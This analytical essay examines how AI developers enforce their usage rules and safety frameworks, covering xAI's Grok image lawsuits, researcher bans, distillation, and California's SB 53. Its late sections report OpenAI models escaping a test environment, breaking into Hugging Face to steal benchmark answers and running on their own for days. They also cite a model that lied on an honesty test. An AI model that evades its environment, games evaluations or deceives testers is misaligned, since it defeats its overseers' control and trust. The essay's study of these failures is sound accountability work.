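Like online platforms, developers of hosted AI models can close an account without a court order, but they have had this power for only a few years and publish much less about how they use it. The most detailed evidence concerns xAI, because the company, its users and people shown in Grok's images have taken disputes to court. For other developers, outsiders have to rely mostly on written policies and what the companies choose to disclose.

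### What outsiders can learn about consistency

For the 2024 comparison of 30 acceptable use policies, Klyman read each policy line by line and noted every use it explicitly prohibited. The shortest list, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, included six of the 127 uses. Anthropic's included 69, and OpenAI's and Cohere's included 46 each.

A policy that lists more prohibited uses isn't necessarily stricter. All 30 policies ban illegal content, so a short policy can cover fraud without mentioning it. A long list also doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, had 44 prohibited uses, as many as Meta and more than any other developer of open-weight models in the sample. Lawyers at Lieff Cabraser have since added the company to their class action against xAI. They allege that Stability AI released its models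 without adequate safeguards and that other companies built "nudify" apps on them.

Developers with different rules can each apply their own evenly, but the differences cause trouble for cloud companies that offer many developers' models. Amazon's cloud business distributed models from seven of the developers in the study, including Amazon itself. Klyman found that Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six less than 60% of the time on whether to name a particular use. If Amazon enforced every policy as written, it might have to punish a customer for a request to one model and ignore the same request to another.

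It would be a more serious inconsistency if one developer banned a small customer but not a large one for the same breach. The policies don't show whether this happens, and developers disclosed little else at the time. Of the 14 developers in a review that Klyman cites, ten gave some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they told users why they had acted. A user who doesn't know the reason for a ban will struggle to show that another user committed the same breach and wasn't banned.

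Those figures are from 2024, and some developers have since published more, such as Anthropic's totals of bans and appeals. But the wider trend has been towards secrecy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular academic assessment of AI developers' disclosures, gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025, when xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the drop doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release, which outsiders would need to know to judge enforcement.

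There is therefore no good evidence on whether AI developers favour their best customers. Klyman suggests that some developers may police chatbots more closely than models that businesses access through a programming interface, because chatbots have more users. Researchers could investigate this by surveying users or asking them to donate their chat logs. Volunteers would probably include many people who felt unfairly treated and few who had escaped a ban, so developers' own records would be a better source.

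### Researchers who break the rules to test them

Safety researchers often have to break a use restriction to find out whether it works. To learn whether a chatbot will help write malware, for example, a researcher has to ask it to, and the request may look just like a criminal's. Klyman cites a study which found that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its use policy. Some developers of research models may leave out use restrictions because they fear deterring this work.

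A ban can also protect a company from embarrassment. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published images from Midjourney that closely resembled scenes from well-known films. They reported that Midjourney had banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened a new account to continue. The company may have had a legitimate rule against such images, but Southen was trying to document the problem.

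In their study of seven developers, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for good-faith research. Developers would promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, independent reviewers could vet people in advance or hear appeals from those whose accounts a developer had closed. The promise about accounts probably matters more, because developers ban users far more often than they sue them.

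In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to waive terms of service that would restrict it. Anthropic's exceptions for cybersecurity and the life sciences also help some researchers. All of these protections are voluntary, and a developer that decides case by case who qualifies can turn away its harshest critics. Having independent reviewers decide instead would remove much of that risk.

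### What Grok did while xAI's rules forbade it

The best-documented example of neglect is the large number of sexual images that xAI's Grok made of real people around New Year 2026. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but its products made sexual images easy to produce. In August 2025 the company released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and videos, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

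Grok was also unusually public. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a paying user of X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. In December 2025 xAI opened image generation to all users of X. The date of Elon Musk's warning in the table comes from Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (2026), and the later dates come from KQED and from a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

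| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI releases Spicy Mode |
| December 2025 | xAI opens image generation to all users of X |
| 6 January 2026 | Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
| 8 January | xAI restricts the feature again |
| Mid-January | xAI announces limits on editing and generating images of people in revealing clothing |
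| Early February | Reuters finds that Grok still makes sexualised images of people who, users tell it, have not consented |

Tech Brew reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days of this period, some of them of children. Many of the images may not have broken xAI's rules, since a picture edited to show a stranger in a bikini is not clearly "pornographic". By July 2026 the policy also banned "undressing or nudifying real persons", which covers more of what users had been requesting.

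Several people say they complained at the time. One plaintiff in the California class action posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. A plaintiff from Ohio counted at least six altered images in two days. KQED reported that both had asked X for help. The influencer Ashley St. Clair alleges that Grok kept making sexual images of her after she told it she did not consent, according to KTVZ.

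Musk had meanwhile joined in. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* recounts that he asked Grok to put his own face on a picture of someone in a bikini and called the result "perfect". He was making fun of himself, not a stranger, but users could reasonably conclude that the company did not mind the trend.

xAI did not need to find and punish each user to enforce its rule. It could have made Grok refuse, which is the cheapest step available to the developer of a hosted model. Instead it opened the feature to everyone and restricted it after a public outcry. This fits the prediction that a company will do little about harm to outsiders until the harm threatens its own reputation. xAI has not explained its decisions in a way that would settle the question of motive, and it may simply have failed to foresee how people would use the feature. That explanation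 works less well for February, when the problem was famous and Reuters could still get Grok to produce such images.

xAI still acted within weeks, much faster than a legislature or a court would have, which supports the case for private enforcement. But until xAI decided to act, nobody else could switch the feature off, and the people in the pictures had no way to make the company hurry.

A developer can also weaken a rule by interpreting it narrowly. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, is suing over fake sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform. In its written defence, described by Claims Journal, the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including that video. It left others online and argues that they did not violate Asato's privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fake. Asato's lawyers will contest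 the privacy argument in court, but the company alone decided which images broke its rules.

### Suing the user

In July 2026 xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, over what its own system had produced for him. The Next Web described the suit as apparently the first of its kind by an AI company, while Brittain called it one of the first. Police had arrested Harwood and three other men in South Carolina earlier that year, according to Maruf. xAI is seeking damages, a ban, and a declaration that Harwood broke its terms.

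The most disputed part of the suit is the indemnity claim. Under xAI's terms, users agree to cover xAI's losses and legal fees if their use of Grok leads someone else to sue the company. xAI wants the court to enforce this agreement against Harwood.

Suppose one of the people in Harwood's alleged images sued xAI and won $500,000, and xAI spent another $100,000 on lawyers. xAI would have to pay the victim, but it could then demand $600,000 from Harwood. If Harwood had only $20,000, xAI would bear the other $580,000. The clause therefore affects only whether the company or the user ultimately pays, not how much the victim receives, and most users could not pay a large award.

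The clause could still make a developer less careful, because a company that expected its users to cover every award would have less reason to spend money on safeguards. For the same reason, Texas courts generally won't let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the contract expressly mentions that negligence, and the clause that Techdirt quotes does not. xAI might therefore recover its costs if a court found that Harwood alone was to blame, and get nothing if the court blamed Grok's poor safeguards.

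Klyman warned in 2024 that developers use their policies to shift responsibility to users, who are often the wrong people to bear it. Someone who deliberately spreads content that encourages self-harm is clearly responsible for it, but a distressed person who asks a chatbot about self-harm needs protection.

### xAI's case and its critics'

xAI's position is simple. It says that a person who sets out to get around its safeguards and make abuse material should answer for it. The company calls Grok a "neutral tool", Tech Brew reported. A court order would also add something to a ban on Harwood's accounts, since a person who keeps opening new accounts under false names may take a judge more seriously than a terms-of-service page.

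xAI also points to the 52,222 suspensions, 73,604 reports and at least 244 arrests listed in its complaint. The arrests are an achievement if xAI's reports led to them, and the number may grow as police work through the cases. There were about 300 reports for every arrest, but many reports may concern the same person or people outside the United States. The figures don't show how much abuse Grok produced, so a high number of reports could mean that xAI was vigilant or that Grok produced a lot of abuse.

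The quality of the reports matters too. According to the class action, a man in Wyoming used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of his stepdaughter at age 11. Techdirt describes the allegation that xAI reported the case but sent only the original, innocent photograph. The company then allegedly did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and for the internet address that would have helped identify him. If so, xAI's count includes at least one report that gave the police very little useful evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers accuse the company of obstructing the investigation, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

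Mike Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. In his Techdirt article, he still objects to xAI's suit against Harwood, because xAI made the abuse easy and its chief executive had publicly enjoyed a milder version of it. Masnick also found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so the company may have had no losses for Harwood to cover. On that reading, the suit was mostly a way for xAI to look tough while other people were suing it.

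Masnick also worries that the legal argument has no obvious limit. xAI claims that Harwood breached its terms, and it could make the same claim against someone who broke a rule unrelated to crime. The indemnity clause is equally broad, since it covers any claim related to a person's use of the service.

Microsoft had a stronger case in 2024, when it sued a group that it accused of stealing API keys (codes that let a customer's software use a paid service) and using them to reach the image generator DALL-E through Microsoft's cloud. The group allegedly made harmful pictures, including intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft could therefore rely on laws against theft and unauthorised access. xAI depends on a contract, and Tech Brew notes that there is no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok. Microsoft also had paying customers to protect from such theft, so the suit served both its own interest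 and the public's.

### The photographer in Arkansas

xAI's second suit makes the motive of shifting liability look more important. On 10 June 2026 police in Bentonville, Arkansas, arrested Russell Bloodworth, a photographer accused of using Grok to turn pictures of young clients into sexual abuse material. They reportedly found about 1,700 abusive images and videos on Bloodworth's phone, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026). Bloodworth faces more than 200 charges.

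In this case the families sued first. One family sued xAI in July, and by 14 August the families' lawyers at Potts Law Firm (2026) had filed a fourth suit, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy. A week later, OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) reported xAI's own suit against Bloodworth. xAI argues that Bloodworth is responsible for the images, according to Schonauer's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

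xAI had known about the arrest or could have known about it for two months, and it sued only after four families had sued xAI. A company in that position would naturally want to bring in the person who allegedly made the images, and courts often allow it. The timing doesn't prove bad faith. But it suggests that the families' lawsuits prompted xAI to sue more than the breach itself did.

A ban on child abuse material exists to stop what Harwood and Bloodworth are accused of doing. Suing them serves that purpose even if it also serves xAI, so neither suit is a perfect example of strategic abuse. The public would lose only if the suits distracted courts from xAI's own conduct, or if xAI used them as a substitute for better safeguards.

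### Terms that reach the people who complain

xAI has used its contracts in a more questionable way against people who say that Grok harmed them. Its Texas suit against St. Clair, filed in January 2026, asks for $75,000 over the clause on where users may bring disputes, KTVZ reported. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms should not apply, since the case concerns images that other people made and not St. Clair's own use of the service. In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit continue.

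The company made a similar argument in the California class action. Three of the four plaintiffs use X, and xAI says they accepted its Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and continuing to use their accounts. According to KQED, the plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had changed the terms during the lawsuit and could not show which sign-up screen each person saw. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping". X would presumably answer that many companies choose a court in advance, and three judges in that California district had already enforced its clause.

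| Person | What xAI wants | How it relates to the rule against sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Harwood | Money, a ban and an order to cover victims' claims | Enforces the rule against an alleged offender |
| Bloodworth | A ruling that the photographer is responsible | Enforces the rule, but after families sued xAI |
| St. Clair | $75,000 and a hearing in Texas | Does not enforce the rule |
| Three plaintiffs who use X | A hearing in Texas | Does not enforce the rule |

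Courts have split over these terms. A woman sued over nude images made with Grok, and in July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer of her suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). But in September a California judge declined to pause or move the class action (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

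A separate ruling could also weaken xAI's suits against abusive users. Austin Skaggs, a Californian who had created a Grok account and typed questions into it, is suing over privacy. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that he had never agreed to the clause in Grok's terms that sends disputes to Texas courts. She found that the sign-up and chat screens had not made the terms conspicuous enough, PPC Land reported. According to Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, both sides accepted that the case belonged in Texas if Skaggs had agreed to the terms.

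If Harwood saw similar screens, Harwood could argue that there was no contract to breach. A Texas judge need not follow the California decision, and the screens may have changed between the two sign-ups. Still, a developer that wants to enforce its safety rules in court has a good reason to make users read and clearly accept them. xAI has continued to rely on its terms in other disputes. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes how xAI invoked an arbitration clause against customers who say the company tricked them into paying for subscriptions.

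xAI also used its record of enforcement as an argument against legislation. When it sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools, it told the court that its terms already banned such images and that it suspended the accounts of people who made them, according to Fortune (2026). A judge refused in September to block the law. The months in which Grok made these images in public must have made the company's argument harder to believe.

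### Whether developers act on distillation first

Henderson and Lemley predicted that developers would enforce the rules that protect their business long before the rules that protect the public. Developers' written policies give this some support. In Klyman's sample of 30 developers, six explicitly prohibited training other models on their outputs, and another 16 prohibited using their models to build a competing service. That is 22 in total, compared with 21 that explicitly prohibited content that harms or sexually exploits children.

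Lawsuits are a poor measure of how much developers care about distillation. Microsoft and xAI both went to court over abusive images and not over distillation. But a developer has little to gain from suing a laboratory in China, where an American judgment would be hard to collect.

Developers have put a lot of effort into stopping it by other means. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so Anthropic had to find the accounts by looking for patterns across many accounts. It said it had built new detection tools and was sharing information with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

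In September 2026 three US security agencies took up the issue, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. A private rule against competition had become a matter of national security, and developers had gained government support that people shown in fake images had struggled for years to get.

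There is a serious security argument for stopping users from copying models through distillation. Anthropic says that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. An army or a secret police force could also obtain it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow the development of such systems, but a company can get some of the same benefit without the chips through distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

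Others see distillation as ordinary engineering. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distilling a competitor's model is not in itself illegal. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons for those developers' progress.

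The security argument would justify a narrower rule than most policies contain. A developer worried about weapons could forbid users to copy a model's dangerous abilities or remove its safeguards. Most policies instead ban building any competing product, which also covers a start-up that wants to train a cheap tutor for schoolchildren. Closing that start-up's account protects the developer's sales and has little to do with the risk of biological weapons. Using fake accounts or stolen credentials is a separate wrong, and a developer can fairly act against it whatever the user's purpose.

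The prediction has so far been wrong about lawsuits. Nobody can test it for account closures, because totals such as Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 combine many kinds of breach. A developer could make it testable by publishing how many accounts it closed for distillation, how many for abuse of other people, and how long it took to act in each case.

### Customers powerful enough to change the rules

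Developers sometimes change a rule to win a large customer rather than overlook a breach of it. OpenAI reportedly did this in January 2024, when it dropped its ban on military uses. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons.

The public could read the new policy, but exceptions in private contracts are much harder to find. Klyman points out that a developer whose policy bans weapons work may negotiate separate terms with a weapons manufacturer, and regulators would have no way of knowing. Seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content and five prohibited some kinds of surveillance, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many customers these bans bind. Anthropic was more open in 2024, when it announced that it could adjust its restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence.

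In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

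The department held that a private supplier should not decide how the military may lawfully use what it buys. That is a reasonable objection to discretionary private enforcement in general, since Anthropic, unlike the government, is not elected. But the department had agreed to the limits in a contract, and it could have bought from someone else.

President Donald Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a label the government normally uses for firms with links to hostile states. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said it contained similar limits.

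The dispute suggests that developers will not always give way to a valuable customer. Anthropic gave up government business and risked losing other customers who work with the military. It may also have gained some goodwill among its staff and the public, so its principles and interests did not entirely conflict. The cost was still far higher than that of banning an ordinary user, and a smaller company might not have been able to bear it.

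The Defense Department wanted weaker limits on its own use of AI while other parts of the government were asking developers to police their users more strictly. This complicates the case for public supervision, because a regulator that answers to the president would be in a difficult position if it had to decide whether a developer should enforce its rules against the military.

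## What binds developers to promises about their own conduct

Developers enforce their own promises to limit their conduct, and keeping one may mean delaying a product while competitors release theirs. The most detailed of these promises are in their safety frameworks, which some laws now require developers to publish and follow.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tests its models and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical.

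| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI promises to do | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against a misaligned model before using it widely inside the company | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough |

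A misaligned model is one that works against its developer's aims, for example by deceiving the people who test it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of the company's managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. OpenAI can also amend the framework. When it published the current version in April 2025, it moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework and into other policies.

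The same version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the last condition, and the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of the least careful company in the field.

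### What the scoring studies measured

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned them into 30 questions, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company got a point for each question if its public documents showed that it had done what the question described. The 16 companies averaged just over half of the points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

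These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and security staff have good reasons to say little. Some of the commitments are also easy to meet. For example, almost any large developer could show that it advances AI safety research.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all in versions from 2025 or earlier. By that count, 60% of the 20 companies had kept the most basic part of their promise. It is harder to find out whether they follow their frameworks. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the *International AI Safety Report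 2026* found outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. One of its cases concerns xAI, which published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In the framework, xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

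Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for the earlier model, and at first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's safety tests covered the new version. Google later said it had run additional tests. Both companies may have had sound technical reasons, but each decided what its own promise meant, and nobody outside the company could overrule that decision before the release.

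### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first major safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a danger threshold, and required the company to pause if it could not provide them.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which includes some breaches that the company found itself. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It concluded that the delay posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months. Few companies are this open about small failures, but Anthropic judged its own breach and loosened the rule without an outsider's approval.

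On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. If Anthropic paused for six months and its competitors did not, the world would still face the risks from their models, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to reduce them.

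Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before the change, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

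Critics answer that the promise was valuable only if it held when competition was fierce. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, so it is a weak excuse to offer people who relied on the promise when they chose to work for Anthropic or defend it in public.

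Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from its models. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, has had the power to approve the outside experts who review those reports. An outside reviewer is a better check on the pressure Karnofsky described than a threshold that Anthropic alone assesses. But a reviewer who finds an unacceptable risk can no longer cite a rule that requires the company to stop.

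### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) and O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describe what these large developers must do:

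- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report on each new model that summarises the risks
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone
- let employees report dangers anonymously, and not retaliate against those who do

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards.

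The incident rule has a significant gap, because a developer that loses control of a model must generally report it only if someone dies or is injured. A loss of control that hurts nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The state will publish summaries of incidents starting in 2027, without naming the companies.

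Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but people harmed when a developer violates its framework cannot sue under the law the way Microsoft sued over Motorola's promise to license patents fairly. The penalty is also small for these companies. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. If delaying a model by a week cost the company 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose nearly $4 million, about four times the maximum penalty for one violation. A court might find several violations, though, and the publicity could hurt more than the fine.

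### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

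Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to count as an adequate safeguard under the framework.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were not required. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only for models that can also carry out a long series of actions without human direction, known as long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing and that the company's experts agreed.

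The text gives OpenAI limited support. Its table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in describing the risk from a High model, but not in the adjoining list of required safeguards. OpenAI did connect the two conditions in another table, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has both long-range autonomy and any High capability. But if the cybersecurity safeguards also depended on autonomy, they would largely repeat what that table already covers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

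OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classified the model as High for cybersecurity without definite proof, because it could not rule this out. But when it lacked a reliable test for long-range autonomy, it relied on substitute tests to conclude that the model did not have that capability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

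The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December, although California has since sued OpenAI over a later incident. It is therefore still unclear whether a developer can defeat an SB 53 claim by reading its own framework narrowly.

OpenAI's position weakened in July 2026, when two of its newer models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). This looked like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said its February model, GPT-5.3-Codex, lacked. The incident doesn't prove that the earlier model had it, but the Midas Project's founder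 asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI then took some expensive precautions. It paused part of its training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. In November the company began letting four outside groups, including METR, assess its safeguards from inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The framework seems to have influenced these steps, but OpenAI took most of them after another company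 had been attacked and the public knew about it.

### Whether a developer can escape by rewriting its framework

A developer cannot undo a breach of its framework by rewriting the framework afterwards. But SB 53 does not stop it from weakening the framework before releasing a model. The developer needs nobody's approval for a material change, though it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It could in principle relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and disclose the change on 31 March.

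Developers have amended their frameworks at convenient times. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It called the revision minor and published it before the release, so outsiders could at least object.

A developer can also keep its detailed promises out of the document that the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding safeguards for each level of risk. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The company identifies it as its framework under SB 53 and still uses the Preparedness Framework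 alongside it.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | The same kinds of weapons plus nuclear and radiological ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| If a model reaches the top level for cyberattacks | OpenAI halts development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | OpenAI does not release the model unless it considers the remaining risk acceptable |
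| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Required at the High level for cyberattacks before wide internal use | None named for any level |

The two documents describe the top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words, but only the voluntary one contains the promise to halt. The legal one covers more dangers in less detail. In February OpenAI defended itself by arguing about what its promise meant. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI might instead answer that the promise is not in its legal framework. A court might not accept this, since the newer legal document says the two together describe OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the older voluntary one for details on how OpenAI decides to release a model.

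### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, from a technology industry group's Disruptive Competition Project, objected that developers could not predict every misuse and that the bill did not define an appropriate safeguard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version is much closer to California's law.

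The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
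|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can seek or impose penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
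| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. More importantly, a European provider must reduce the risk whatever its framework says, so it cannot remove the duty by deleting a promise. But the provider still proposes its own risk levels, and the Commission would have to show that the provider's measures were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how it will use them.

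### Whether binding promises become smaller promises

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. The separate compliance documents from Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence that this happens. Companies may also disclose less. The Midas Project could build its case partly because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its monitoring, and a company's lawyers might advise it to make its next account vaguer.

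But companies also weaken promises that no law requires them to keep. Anthropic removed its pause pledge from its voluntary policy, not from its legal framework, and blamed competition and too little regulation. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. OpenAI's clause about competitors also predates the law. The commercial pressure on voluntary promises is therefore at least as well documented as the effect of legal penalties.

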